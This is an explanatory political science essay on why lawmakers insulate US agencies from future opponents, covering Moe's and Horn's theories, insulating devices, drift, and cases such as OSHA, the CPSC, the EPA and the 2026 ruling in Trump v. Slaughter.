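# Why politicians insulate agencies from their successors, and why the protection often fails

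## What is an insulated agency, and why would politicians want one?

Political insurance theory is a political science account of why politicians create public agencies they cannot fully control. A party that has just won power can choose an agency's officials, set its budget and change its instructions. Yet winners often write laws that give away part of this power by creating posts whose holders they cannot dismiss, fixing an agency's tasks in statute, or letting it raise its own money. The theory holds that they do this because they expect their opponents to govern one day and to inherit every means of control the winners keep.

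The idea grew mainly out of research on the United States. From the late 1980s, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that fear of future rivals shapes the design of American agencies. Murray Horn, in a 1995 book, explained similar choices by the costs of making and changing laws. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, de Figueiredo (2001) used game theory to work out which groups would protect their programmes, and when. Eric Patashnik, another political scientist, studied which reforms survive once they are law.

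### Agencies, coalitions and independence

There is no official list of American federal agencies, because Congress defines the word differently in different laws and courts settle doubtful cases one at a time. In *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, Selin (2013) defines an agency as any executive body whose leaders the president appoints and the Senate confirms, or any part of such a body that both Congress and the president recognise as distinct. Her definition includes both the Department of Homeland Security and the small nuclear detection office inside it.

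Insulation means the features of an agency's design that make it hard for later politicians to redirect it. The enacting coalition, which is the group of politicians and interest groups whose agreement creates a law or an agency, puts those features there. *Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design*, a study of 141 federal agencies that Congress created between 1879 and 1988, uses the term "enacting coalition" for people who choose a design partly to make interference harder for later coalitions. An enacting coalition may be short-lived, because its members may agree on little beyond the bill and the next election can break up the coalition.

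"Independent agency" is the more familiar phrase, but it has two different legal meanings in the United States. One definition in the federal code describes an independent establishment as one outside the executive departments. Courts have more often looked for a board whose members serve fixed terms and whom the president can remove only for cause. Selin points out that the Federal Communications Commission does not meet the courts' test, since its statute contains no removal protection, while six bureaus inside ordinary departments have such protection. She therefore treats independence as a matter of degree and scores 321 agencies and bureaus on 50 design features.

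### The devices

A new president who dislikes an agency can fire its leaders, fill vacancies with allies, issue new orders, cut its budget request or fold it into another body. A hostile Congress can withhold its money. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, matches the common insulating devices to the presidential powers that each one weakens. With the devices that work against legislators added, the list runs as follows:

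| Device | What the law provides | Interference it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | The president may dismiss an official only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty | Firing officials over policy disagreements |
| Fixed terms, often staggered | Posts fall vacant on set dates, a few at a time | Replacing the whole leadership after an election |
| Party-balanced board | Only a set number of members may belong to the same party | Filling every seat with party loyalists |
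| Detailed statute | The law spells out what the agency must do | Changing policy by executive order |
| Required procedures | The agency must give notice, take comments and build a record before it makes a rule | Quick or quiet reversals |
| Funding outside the annual budget | The agency collects and spends money of its own | Starving the agency, or threatening to |
| Exemption from budget review | The agency's budget bypasses the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office | White House cuts to the agency's request |
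| Court review | People whom a decision affects can sue | Ignoring the statute or its procedures |

Fixed terms depend largely on removal protection, because a fourteen-year term means little if the president can end it at any time. In the United States, that protection has recently lost most of its legal basis. In 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to resign because he wanted his own appointees on the body that polices unfair business practices. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt fired him. Two years later, the Supreme Court held in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that a president could not remove such commissioners for political reasons.

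In March 2025 President Trump fired another FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the only reason she received was that her service was "inconsistent" with the administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump, six to three, and overruled the 1935 decision. Similar removal protections at dozens of other boards are now legally precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and upheld their protection the same day.

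Free removal also weakens party balance. The FTC normally has three members from the president's party and two from the other. The BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* quotes Justice Elena Kagan, who warned at an earlier stage of the case that a president who could fire commissioners might extinguish the bipartisanship of such agencies. The usual party-balancing rule, as Lewis gives it, caps the number of members from any one party. Such a cap makes it easy to end bipartisanship because it does not by itself oblige a president to fill the remaining seats.

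Procedures are legally safer, since the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general rules for how agencies work. The best-known American procedure requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. This takes time and gives the groups the law was meant to help advance notice of a change and a chance to object. It is less clear whether it affects what the agency finally decides. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, reports critics' view that such controls work only when the original law gave clear guidance and courts reliably enforce the requirements. He also cites a 1998 test by Steven Balla, who examined a new system for paying doctors and found that the health agency in charge responded more to physicians who expected lower fees than to those the system was supposed to benefit. Procedures probably delay a hostile successor more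 reliably than they keep an agency to its original policy.

Congress can also set quorum rules, which stop a board from acting when too few members are present, or require supermajority votes. On a board where the president's party holds a bare majority, a supermajority rule gives the minority a say in every decision. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency may act slowly or not at all as a result. That matters a good deal to a coalition that wants an agency to do something. A quorum rule can prevent opponents from using the agency for new purposes, but it cannot prevent them from leaving it idle.

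The Federal Reserve shows how much insulation these devices can provide together. Its seven governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, the longest in the federal government, and five must be present for the board to act. The bank takes no money from Congress's annual appropriations. On Selin's scales, where the average agency scores zero and the standard deviation is one, it scores 1.87 for the independence of its decision-makers and 3.82 for that of its policy decisions. The White House's drug policy office, whose director works closely with the president, scores 0.28 and −0.73 on the same measures.

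### Insulation as insurance

In 1938 Senator Harry Truman wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission, an insulated board, to regulate the nation's waterways. "Transportation should be no political football," he said. He and his allies feared that a cabinet department would change policy with each administration. Lewis observes that Truman would not have needed to keep waterway regulation out of presidents' control if he had been certain that present and future presidents would share his views.

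Insulating an agency is like taking out insurance. The insured event is loss of power, especially unfriendly turnover, when power passes from the agency's creators to their political opponents. Political uncertainty is the coalition's doubt about whether it will still hold power later. The payout is a policy that continues under people who would rather end it. Scholars of constitutional courts use the same comparison for parties that strengthen judges before leaving office.

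A coalition that insulates an agency gives up control and effectiveness now. It gives up control because if the next president cannot fire an official, neither can this one. It gives up effectiveness because rigid mandates and slow procedures hamper the agency even in work that its creators want done. De Figueiredo quotes Moe, who writes that winning groups end up choosing structures they "would never favor on technical grounds alone".

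A simple calculation shows when the bargain pays. Let *V* be the value to the coalition of keeping its policy alive under its opponents, *p* the chance that those opponents take over, and *c* the premium. Let *s₀* be the chance that the policy survives them without insulation, and *s₁* the chance that it survives with it. Insulation is worth buying when

*p* × (*s₁* − *s₀*) × *V* > *c*.

Suppose the coalition has an even chance of losing power, and insulation would raise the policy's chance of survival from 30 to 70 per cent. The coalition should give up at most 20 per cent of *V* for insulation (0.5 × 0.4). If insulation guaranteed survival (*s₁* = 1), the limit would rise to 35 per cent.

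Nobody can guarantee that the protection will last. A householder's insurer is a separate company that owes the money under a contract, but a coalition has only its own statute. If the coalition loses power, a new majority can, in principle, repeal that statute and remove the protections along with the policy. Lewis raises this objection to Moe's theory and to related accounts. Even long-established agencies can be eliminated, as when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995. Opponents can also keep an agency but change its rules. Selin notes that Congress has amended the Department of Energy's founding statute more than 40 times since 1977. Many such amendments may be friendly or trivial, but few agencies still operate under the rules they started with.

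A statute can protect an agency from later politicians because laws are hard to change. American law has several veto points, which are people or bodies that must consent to a change in the law, such as a second legislative chamber or a president. Winning one election seldom gives a party control of all of them, and Moe bases his explanation on that fact. In a parliamentary system where one party holds a majority, that party controls both the government and the legislature, so a statute protects much less. Courts can also end the protection without a vote in Congress, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down the FTC's removal protection.

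The comparison with insurance also makes insulation look better than it is. Household insurance pays out at the insurer's expense, but when insulation works, much of the burden falls on voters who chose the other side and do not get the change they voted for.

### Two kinds of drift

Insulating an agency can protect a policy from later politicians, but it can also make the agency's own officials more likely to depart from it. Suppose a coalition creates an agency to inspect every chemical plant once a year. The coalition stays in power, but the inspectors prefer advising companies to fining them and begin to overlook violations. This is bureaucratic drift, in which an agency departs from what its creators wanted because its own officials have other aims. Now suppose the inspectors remain strict, but the opposition wins the next election and installs a director who tells them to stop issuing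 fines. This is coalitional drift, in which later politicians direct the agency away from its creators' aims. Gersen calls it legislative drift.

The remedies conflict. To deal with lax inspectors, the coalition wants the power to dismiss the director and cut the budget. But once the opposition wins, it can use the same powers to stop the inspections. *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) describes a version of this dilemma. When one party controls Congress and the presidency, legislators worry less that the president will steer agencies away from what they want, so in theory they should give agencies broad authority. But every unified government ends, and its successors may then use that authority for their own purposes.

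A detailed statute partly avoids the conflict because it binds both the inspectors and the next director. But it also makes the agency less able to adapt to changes, such as a new kind of plant that legislators did not foresee.

### Expertise, blame and rivals already in office

Politicians also hand decisions to agencies for reasons unrelated to losing power, such as a lack of knowledge. Gersen gives the example of a rule that requires automatic seat belts in cars. The rule may save few lives if drivers can easily disconnect the belts, or if people who feel safer drive more aggressively, and specialists can judge such effects better than legislators can. In many formal models of delegation, politicians give an agency more discretion the greater their uncertainty is compared with the agency's, and less when its aims differ from their own.

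A coalition that wants an agency's expertise should therefore generally write a loose statute that leaves room for judgement, while one that wants insurance against its successors should generally write a tight one. But Moe also lists professional staff among the insulating devices, on the ground that professionals defend their own autonomy, so the presence of experts is not enough to establish the motive.

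Blame avoidance is harder to distinguish from insurance, because it can also lead politicians to make an agency independent. De Figueiredo cites the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold's argument that legislators often do not want to answer for a policy and would rather blame an independent agency. A legislator who escapes blame for an unpopular decision benefits while still in office, and would benefit even if his party were certain to win the next election, whereas insurance would then have no value.

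Congress may also insulate an agency from a president who is already hostile. Lewis argues that legislators insulate agencies mainly because their aims differ from those of presidents, current as well as future. Since boards with fixed terms can come from several motives, the existence of such a board is weak evidence for the insurance theory. Better evidence would be that coalitions insulate agencies more when they have more reason to expect defeat.

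## How does Moe explain agencies designed to outlast their creators?

Terry Moe was arguing with scholars of public administration who, as de Figueiredo describes them, wanted government agencies to copy private firms. On that view, better managers could fix an agency hampered by its own rules. Moe replied that agencies work badly because their designers have good reasons to design them that way. "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," he wrote in a 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the chapter, collects this and other key passages. He extended the argument in two 1990 essays.

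### Authority without an owner

Moe begins with interest groups because he thinks legislators mostly respond to what organised groups ask for. Suppose a union federation wants safer factories and knows that no opponent will ever threaten its hold on government. It still has to rely on inspectors who know more about factory hazards than it does and whom it cannot watch at work. Moe expects such a group to ask for professional staff, whose training makes their conduct fairly predictable, and to give them reasonable freedom. This imaginary agency can serve as a benchmark for good design.

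Real groups depart from the benchmark because nobody owns public authority. Shareholders keep a firm until they sell it, but a group that wins control of government keeps it only until another group wins. In a 1991 passage that de Figueiredo quotes, Moe writes that an agency's structures "'belong' to whoever happens to be in authority". A new group in power therefore has the legal right to destroy the structures it inherits.

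Successors often have a motive to undo an agency. Moe's *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) contrasts politics with markets, where someone who dislikes a deal can walk away. A factory owner who loses the fight over a safety law must obey it or leave the country. The agency that enforces the law therefore has enemies from its first day, and they may use any later political victory against it.

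The federation can anticipate this while it still has influence over the law. So, besides a detailed statute and court-like procedures, it asks for few political appointees and for the agency to be placed in a friendly part of government. This makes the agency clumsier than the benchmark, but a nimble agency would respond just as readily to opponents who gained control of it.

Moe offers three reasons why legislators would agree to give up control. The winning group presses them to protect its victory from later political interference. The power to intervene can also be a burden, since both sides will pressure whoever holds it in every later dispute. Finally, serious oversight is slow and difficult, and legislators usually have better uses for their time. He argues that they do value "particularized control", the ability to intervene in particular matters rather than to steer policy as a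 whole.

The most doubtful step in Moe's argument is the inference that opponents will sabotage an agency because they can. Rivals who expect to take turns in office may leave each other's programmes alone, and de Figueiredo later modelled when they would. But the argument requires only a serious risk of sabotage, since a group does not have to be sure of sabotage to guard against it.

### What the agency's enemies get

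Fear of the future would produce a rigid agency even if its friends wrote every word of the law. Usually they do not. American bills have to pass so many veto points that opponents can often block one, and the winners must buy their consent. Moe calls this second source of bad design political compromise. Opponents who cannot stop an agency from coming into existence will try to make it weak, and they ask for nearly the reverse of what its friends want:

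| Part of the design | What friends ask for | What opponents ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Professionals, with few political appointees | Appointment rules that let politicians direct the agency |
| Oversight | As little as possible | Ways for politicians to get at the agency |
| Procedures | Court-like decisions that keep outside pressure away | Rights to give evidence, appeal and delay |
| Grounds for decisions | A detailed mandate that dictates the agency's course | "Objective" assessments of each decision's consequences |

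Supporters and opponents both worsen an agency's design, but in different ways. Supporters who fear what future politicians will do to the agency insulate it from political control, while opponents who bargain over its design expose it to that control. An agency shaped by both may have a mandate too rigid for its managers to adapt and an appointment system that lets a hostile president choose those managers.

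Procedures are harder to attribute to one side. An agency's supporters may want its decisions to go through formal hearings and courts because judges are harder to pressure than administrators, while its opponents may want the same hearings because each one is a chance to delay. The finished statute alone doesn't show which side asked for them. The bargaining record can help if it shows who proposed a feature and who opposed it.

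In the best-known rival account, Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained an agency's rules and reporting requirements as the enacting coalition's way of keeping its bureaucrats loyal. Moe objects that their analysis ignores the coalition's defeated opponents. If he is right, some of the procedures they saw as tools of control are concessions to people who wanted the agency to fail.

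### What presidents add

Moe expects presidents to resist special interests more than legislators do, and to want a coherent bureaucracy that they can direct from the centre, because the public holds them responsible for the whole government's performance and they care about their place in history. A president will therefore usually prefer an agency inside a department, under a head he can dismiss, to an independent board. This puts him at odds with the agency's supporters even when he shares their goals. *Presidents and the Politics of Structure* (Moe and Wilson, 1994) builds on this point by treating the presidency as a powerful institution in its own right and analysing the structural issues that affect its balance with the other branches.

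Presidents can also act after a law has passed. According to Wikisum's notes on a 1985 essay by Moe, he thought presidents use the tools that are easiest to change. They move policy decisions into the White House and fill agencies with loyal appointees. He saw both practices grow more aggressive from Franklin Roosevelt to Ronald Reagan.

One such tool is the White House office that reviews agencies' draft rules. According to The Regulatory Review's *CPSC Commissioners Debate Regulatory Reform* (2017), the office then reviewed rules from agencies whose heads the president could remove at will. Commissions whose members he could remove only for good cause were exempt from review, so they had both forms of insulation.

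The contest over an agency's structure continues after it opens. Opponents look for new ways to hamper it, supporters defend it, and each president tries to control it. Its career officials also become political actors, who want a quiet and secure life. Moe still thinks founding choices usually last longest and matter most, which is why groups fight so hard over them.

### Three agencies from the early 1970s

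Moe tested these ideas on three American agencies that regulate safety, health and pollution. He attributed their unusual designs to a shift in power that had brought consumer, labour and environmental groups into fights that business had once dominated. Many observers instead credited new thinking about good government.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, or OSHA, is Moe's clearest case because the two sides stated their wishes in public. In January 1968 President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a national job safety law. According to MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, Johnson's bill would have let the Secretary of Labor set and enforce standards for 50 million workers. Inspectors could have entered a workplace without warning or permission. The unions supported the bill. Industry, led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, attacked the Secretary's broad powers and defended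 the role of the states. Business stood to gain from state control because states with strict safety laws tended to lose factories to states with lax ones.

Johnson's bill never came to a vote. In 1969 his Republican successor, Richard Nixon, proposed a version that gave the Labor Department less power, relied more on the states and let a commission appointed by the president make the final decisions on enforcement. Business representatives had suggested all three changes. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress but still needed Nixon's signature. The law he signed in December 1970 was a compromise between rival bills, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

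According to OSHA's own anniversary history, the law divided the work among three bodies. OSHA, inside the Labor Department, sets and enforces standards. The law placed a research institute in the department then responsible for health. An independent commission hears employers' challenges to enforcement.

Moe traces this "ingeniously fragmented set of bureaucratic arrangements" to business, which won it through compromise. In his account, the unions were responsible for the law's "awkward agency-forcing mechanisms", which oblige an agency to act whether or not its leaders want to. Because the unions' agency sat in a department whose head answered to the president, they could not count on its leaders and had to rely on the law's instructions to it.

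The record supports Moe's account of the review commission, because business had asked for one and the unions' preferred bill had given enforcement to the Secretary. It gives less support to his account of the separate research institute. MacLaury reports that the labour and health departments had fought over the whole programme since 1966, when their joint task force deadlocked over which of them would run it. Johnson's bill, which the unions backed, already left the scientific work to the health department. At least part of the fragmentation probably came from rivalry between the departments rather than from an attempt to cripple the agency.

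Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, after a temporary advisory body recommended a permanent, independent commission. The body's final report, as summarised by a senator at a U.S. Senate hearing, put the annual toll of accidents involving consumer products at 20 million injuries and 30,000 deaths. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Regulation of Consumer Product Safety* (2026) presents the commission as an excellent example of why governments need bodies that can carry out their legal duties free of political pressure. Moe, by contrast, concluded that the commission's structure served as "a means of political attack and defense" and was never a way to pursue its mandate effectively.

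Regulation's *Back-Door Rulemaking* (1984) reports that the original law set very tight deadlines for the commission's safety standards and forced it to rely on outside groups that offered to draft them. In Moe's scheme, the commission's independence and the deadlines look like the work of supporters who feared that later officials would delay. The drafting rule looks more like a concession to opponents, because it gave outsiders, potentially including the regulated industries, a role in the agency's main task.

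The commission promised to start forty standard-setting proceedings in 1975 alone, but by 1978 it had issued only three mandatory standards. The rules that required it to hurry and kept it from writing its own first drafts could explain the shortfall, though so could an unrealistic plan. Congress loosened both rules in 1978. Three years later, however, it added new obstacles, including an extra public notice before the commission could propose a rule.

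The president's influence is easiest to see at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Nixon assembled the EPA in 1970 from offices scattered across the government and put it under a single administrator whom he could dismiss at will. The White House also reviews its rules. Congress, in the Clean Air Act of 1970, set deadlines for cutting pollution and let citizens sue the agency when it failed to carry out its duties. In Moe's terms, the single administrator and White House review give the president control, while the deadlines and lawsuits protect environmental groups against presidents who do not share their aims. He called the result "a confounding mixture of congressional and presidential bureaucracy" that matched nobody's idea of an effective agency.

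These cases make Moe's mechanism believable, but they are a narrow test of it. All three agencies date from the same few years and regulate industries that were organised and hostile. An agency that maps coastlines or pays pensions may have no opponents strong enough to force a compromise. Moe also gives no rule for weighing his three forces, so he can attribute almost any awkward feature to one of them once he knows the feature exists. Predicting the features from the balance of power before the bill passed would be harder and more convincing.

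### Why a statute lasts longer in Washington than in Westminster

Moe and Caldwell (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government*, emphasize the veto points that shield American laws from repeal. In a passage that de Figueiredo quotes, they write that whatever does become law "is securely protected against reversal in the future".

Defending an agency takes less political strength than founding it, because its creators have to win at every veto point, while its defenders only have to block changes at one. An agency can therefore survive after the coalition that enacted it breaks up. Moe notes that its defenders can be a weaker coalition than the original, a different one, or legislators who come together for a single vote.

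Suppose opponents must control the House, the Senate and the presidency to repeal a law, and have an even chance of winning each. If the three contests were independent, they would win all of them one time in eight. Where a single chamber decides, they would have an even chance of repeal. The real American chance of winning all three is higher than one in eight because the same national mood affects each contest, but a large minority in the Senate can block most bills, which helps protect the agency.

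"Securely protected" is still too strong. Congress rewrote the product safety commission's procedures twice within nine years of creating it. Veto points also protect an agency only against changes that need a new law. An agency that depends on annual appropriations needs a new law every year to get its money, so veto points help its opponents, who need to control only one to block its funding.

The law remains an obstacle to abolishing or merging an agency. A recent budget request, which the National Consumers League opposes, proposed moving the product safety commission's functions into the Department of Health and Human Services, where a president would have more control over them. The move requires legislation, which the request sought from Congress. It also sought to cut funding by 10 per cent and staff by 14 per cent.

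Moe and Caldwell conclude that writing protections into an agency's statute does not work in a parliamentary system where one party has a majority. Such governments would therefore have less reason to burden their agencies with rules that provide so little protection. The number of veto points matters more than whether the system is parliamentary. A coalition government or a strong second chamber can create some of the difficulty in changing statutes that exists in the United States.

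Politicians in a one-majority system have to make reversing their policies unattractive, because they cannot make it legally difficult. They can leave a policy to career civil servants who stay on after elections. They can work it out through regular consultation with the groups it affects, so that a sudden change would anger people whose cooperation the next government needs. Or the parties can agree informally to keep some of each other's policies.

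The Bank of England's control over interest rates has lasted even though a majority in Parliament could have ended it at any time. The Labour government gave the Bank this power in 1997, and the Conservatives opposed the legislation. They later accepted the arrangement and kept it throughout their fourteen years in government from 2010, at first in coalition. The likely reaction of investors probably protected the arrangement better than the statute did.

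### Is the danger always the same?

Moe treats the threat from future opponents as a given in a democracy, but de Figueiredo objects that it varies a great deal. Japan's Liberal Democrats governed continuously from 1955 until the early 1990s, so they had far less reason to fear a successor than either American party did. The threat also differs between interest groups within one country, as it did for business and environmental groups in the United States before the Second World War.

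Moe's original purpose was to show that public agencies differ from private firms because politics shapes them. The objection does not undermine that argument, which requires only that all agencies face some danger. But if every group faces the same threat, the threat cannot explain why one agency is a protected commission and another answers directly to the president. Moe can attribute the difference to compromise and to presidents, which do vary from case to case, but then fear of losing power no longer explains it. De Figueiredo addresses this problem by making each side's electoral chances a variable in a formal model.

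### Does insulation cheat the voters?

Moe is blunt about the burden that insulation puts on voters who chose the other side. According to Wikisum's notes on one of his 1990 essays, he called political institutions "weapons of coercion and redistribution" and complained that his colleagues studied them only as forms of cooperation.

He also rejects two common ways of reconciling the losers to their position. One is that the winners could compensate them and still be better off. Moe replies that such bargains seldom happen because they are so hard to negotiate and enforce, and that winners who do not need the losers' votes have no reason to compensate them. The other is that the losers accepted the democratic rules and therefore their results. Moe replies that people are born into a political system, never agreed to it and cannot easily leave.

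A better defence of insulation starts from the voters' own interests. In *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Stephenson (2008) accepts, for the sake of argument, his opponents' assumptions that policy should follow the majority, that presidents respond to voters but bureaucrats do not, and that agencies have no special expertise. He shows that these assumptions do not justify giving presidents as much control as possible, although most scholars had concluded that they did. Presidents almost never share the position of the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side. Republicans are usually to the right of that voter and Democrats to the left. Their positions may average out over the decades, but at any given time policy is off-centre.

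A small example shows how an insulated agency can help the median voter. Suppose the median voter is at 0 on a line, and presidents are at −1 or +1 with equal probability. Without insulation, policy is always one unit away from what the median voter wants. If an agency permanently at +1 has half the influence over policy, policy stays at +1 under a president at +1 but moves to 0 under a president at −1. The median voter is better off half the time and never worse off, even though the agency is biased and unaccountable.

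More generally, let *w* be the agency's share of influence and *b* its distance from the median voter. If the voter's loss is the square of the distance between policy and 0, so that large misses count for more, the average loss is

(1 − *w*)² + *w*²*b*².

The first term is the loss from swings between presidents, which insulation reduces, and the second is the loss from the agency's bias, which insulation increases. The total loss is smallest when *w* = 1/(1 + *b*²). The best share is therefore one half for an agency at distance 1 and one fifth for an agency at distance 2. It keeps falling as the agency's bias grows, but it never reaches zero.

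Stephenson finds the same pattern in his fuller model, where some insulation is best except in special cases. The best amount of insulation falls as the agency becomes more biased and as presidents' views come closer to the majority's. It also falls when voters change their minds quickly or need sudden changes of policy, because an insulated agency dampens welcome changes as well as erratic ones.

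This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that all insulation is undemocratic. It is a much weaker defense of the agencies built by the coalitions Moe describes, which choose the amount of insulation to suit themselves. Suppose a coalition builds an agency at distance 2 and secures half the influence for it. The median voter's average loss is then 1.25, compared with 1 under no insulation. An agency at that distance helps the median voter only if its share of influence stays below two fifths. Opponents who bargain over the agency's design may push its share below that level, since they want politicians to be able to influence it. But they also want the agency to do its job badly, and the example doesn't count the harm from that.

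## How does Horn explain why lawmakers tie their successors' hands?

In Moe's account, interest groups ask lawmakers to insulate an agency from later politicians. Murray Horn argues that lawmakers agree because durable laws earn them more support. Groups trade votes, money and effort for legislation, and they offer less for a law they expect the next government to undo.

Horn was Secretary to the New Zealand Treasury when he published *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995), which began as his Harvard doctoral thesis. In the *Introduction* he notes that critics in many countries complain that public bodies lack incentives to perform well and are not accountable enough to elected representatives, yet the arrangements they dislike are common and long-lasting. He argues that this is because the arrangements solve problems for the lawmakers who choose them.

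### The price of a law that may not last

Lawmakers often collect a group's support early, while the group may wait years for most of the benefits it gets in return. The *Series editors' preface* to the book describes the lawmakers' task as making their deals with "forward-looking constituents" more durable.

Suppose a law is worth $10 million a year to a group of farmers. It is certain to last the first year, and then has the same chance *s* of surviving each further year. Ignoring interest, the law is worth 10/(1 − *s*) million dollars on the day it passes, which is $50 million if *s* is 80 per cent and $100 million if *s* is 90 per cent. Halving the yearly risk of repeal doubles the law's value, and so the most that the farmers would give for it.

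This gives lawmakers a reason to insulate an agency even if they don't care about its work. A legislator who plans to retire after one more term still gains from protecting the law, because the farmers give their support in advance.

Horn's argument depends on a law's supporters looking ahead. Johnson's *Murray Horn Revisited* quotes a passage in which Horn points to the "heated disputes" over who will carry out a law and by what procedures. Such disputes would be hard to explain if groups cared only about getting the bill passed. They are better evidence about organised groups than about ordinary voters, who rarely follow them.

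### Four costs

Transaction costs are the costs of making and enforcing a bargain, not including the price. Horn identifies four that reduce the support lawmakers can get from a law.

The simplest cost is lawmakers' own time and effort. Hawke points out in *Binding successors*, a review of the book, that time spent refining one bill is not available for other purposes. Agency costs arise because lawmakers rely on officials whose aims may differ from theirs. They include the expense of choosing, watching and correcting those officials, plus the harm done when officials still depart from lawmakers' aims. Commitment costs are the support that lawmakers lose because people doubt the law will last. Finally, uncertainty about who will gain or lose from the law makes cautious supporters offer less support.

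Affected groups also spend time and money when they have to attend hearings or bring complaints after a law passes. Johnson counts this together with the lawmakers' effort, while Hawke counts it separately.

Reducing one cost often raises another. A detailed statute may take months of bargaining, but it leaves officials little room to pursue their own aims. A statute that only tells a minister to act in the public interest is quick to write, but it lets the next minister reverse the policy. Horn expects an enacting coalition to choose the form of organisation with the lowest total cost.

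### Courts, commissions, bureaus and state companies

In *Legislative choice of regulatory forms*, Fiorina (1982) had already asked when Congress would create a regulatory agency instead of writing a law for the courts to enforce. He found several possible answers, most of them compatible. Horn's costs are a single way to compare the options.

In an invented example, a government wants to limit the fares that private ferry companies charge islanders. If the policy worked perfectly and lasted, it would earn the government 100 units of support. The illustrative figures below show how much support the government would lose under each form of organisation.

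| Source of lost support | Detailed statute, enforced by courts | Independent commission | Agency under a minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers' time and effort | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Officials who pursue their own aims | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Doubt that the policy will last | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Uncertainty about who gains or loses | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **60** | **55** | **60** |

The commission is slightly better than the alternatives. Lawmakers would need a lot of time to set a fare for every route, and a fixed fare could bankrupt a company if fuel prices rose or overcharge passengers if they fell. A minister could adjust fares easily, but the next minister could let the companies charge what they liked. The commission's main drawback is that its members are hard to dismiss if they favour the companies.

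If there is only one route and its running costs are stable, writing the fare into law takes less effort (10 units instead of 25) and creates less uncertainty (10 instead of 20). The total loss under the statute is then only 35 units, and lawmakers should leave enforcement to the courts. If instead the original routes remain but the governing party expects to stay in power for decades, doubt about the policy's future adds 5 units of loss under every form. The total loss is then 30 units for the ministerial agency, 45 for the commission and 55 for the statute.

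The government could also run the boats itself, through either a tax-funded bureau or a state-owned enterprise. Hawke reports that Horn expects an enterprise where a public body can sell what it produces. Sales fund the enterprise, which has fewer civil service rules and a board with some independence from the legislature. An enterprise suits a ferry line, which sells tickets, but a bureau would probably run a lifeboat service, which cannot sensibly sell rescues. Ticket sales also give lawmakers a rough measure of performance and make the ferry line less dependent on each year's budget.

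How much lawmakers settle in the statute also depends on the number of beneficiaries. Three freight companies with large ferry bills can send lawyers to every hearing, so lawmakers can leave many decisions to officials. At the extreme, lawmakers can let an industry regulate itself, and Hawke suggests New Zealand's advertising complaints board as an example. Twenty thousand islanders who each save a few dollars will not attend hearings, so they will give lawmakers little credit for anything the statute does not settle in advance.

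Hawke considers Horn's account of the civil service a highlight of the book. From the nineteenth century on, many governments appointed officials by competitive examination and restricted their dismissal. The usual explanations are that governments wanted to end corruption and hire able people. Horn adds that these rules help a government commit to its policies, because a successor that cannot fill a bureau with its own supporters will find it harder to undo them.

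Hawke also suspects that an ingenious enough analyst could explain any institution this way. Nobody can directly observe the figures in the ferry table, so an analyst who already knows that a commission exists can choose numbers that favour it. A fairer test would start from a visible event that changes one cost, such as a dominant party losing its hold on power, and predict how the design of new agencies should change.

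New Zealand is an awkward case for a theory of lasting commitments, because it has had only one legislative chamber since 1950 and a single party usually controlled it until the mid-1990s. Governments reorganised the public service in the 1980s and 1990s, and Hawke notes that they undid some of the devices earlier legislators had used to protect their decisions. He adds that Horn's ideas clearly informed the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which required governments to publish their budget aims and explain departures from sound finance. A later majority could repeal such an Act, so it probably restrains governments mainly by exposing them to criticism. That fits Moe and Caldwell's account of one-majority systems.

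The theory also depends on elections. Johnson thought it described politics in New Zealand's capital well, but he had difficulty applying it to foreign aid. Donors and governments negotiate aid bargains between themselves, and the intended beneficiaries have little power to punish either side for abandoning a bargain.

### Independence from successors is independence from creators

The ferry commission offered more protection against later governments than the ministerial agency did, but less control over officials. Horn and Kenneth Shepsle, a political scientist at Harvard, discussed this conflict in 1989, arguing that reducing coalitional drift can increase bureaucratic drift. Shepsle developed the idea in a 1992 article.

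Another set of invented numbers illustrates when the exchange is worthwhile. Independent ferry commissioners deliver 70 per cent of what the creators want, whoever governs. A minister delivers 95 per cent while the creators govern and 20 per cent while their opponents do. If the opponents govern for a share *p* of the time, the minister delivers 95 − 75*p* per cent on average, so independence does better only when *p* is above one third. A coalition that expects to be out of office one year in five would do better to keep the agency under a minister, which would deliver 80 per cent on average.

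The choice of officials changes this threshold, because a coalition that can appoint people who share its aims gives up less when it stops supervising them. If the commissioners deliver 85 per cent, the coalition gains from independence once its opponents govern more than about 13 per cent of the time.

Lawmakers can partly avoid this problem by getting rules finished quickly. MacDonald and McGrath studied American laws from 1995 to 2014 and agency rules from 1997 to 2014. Congress was more likely to set deadlines for new rules when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency. Agencies also finished rules faster in those periods, and faster still when they had a deadline. A coalition that acts quickly can supervise the officials while it still holds power, and its successors then have to repeal a finished rule instead of redirecting an unfinished one. These results do not show that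 hurried rules last longer.

### A bargain among people already in office

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), argue that the House, the Senate and the president can all gain by limiting their own power to interfere with an agency. The three agree on a policy, but afterwards each would like to pull the agency toward its own preferences. This explanation of agency design does not rely on the next election.

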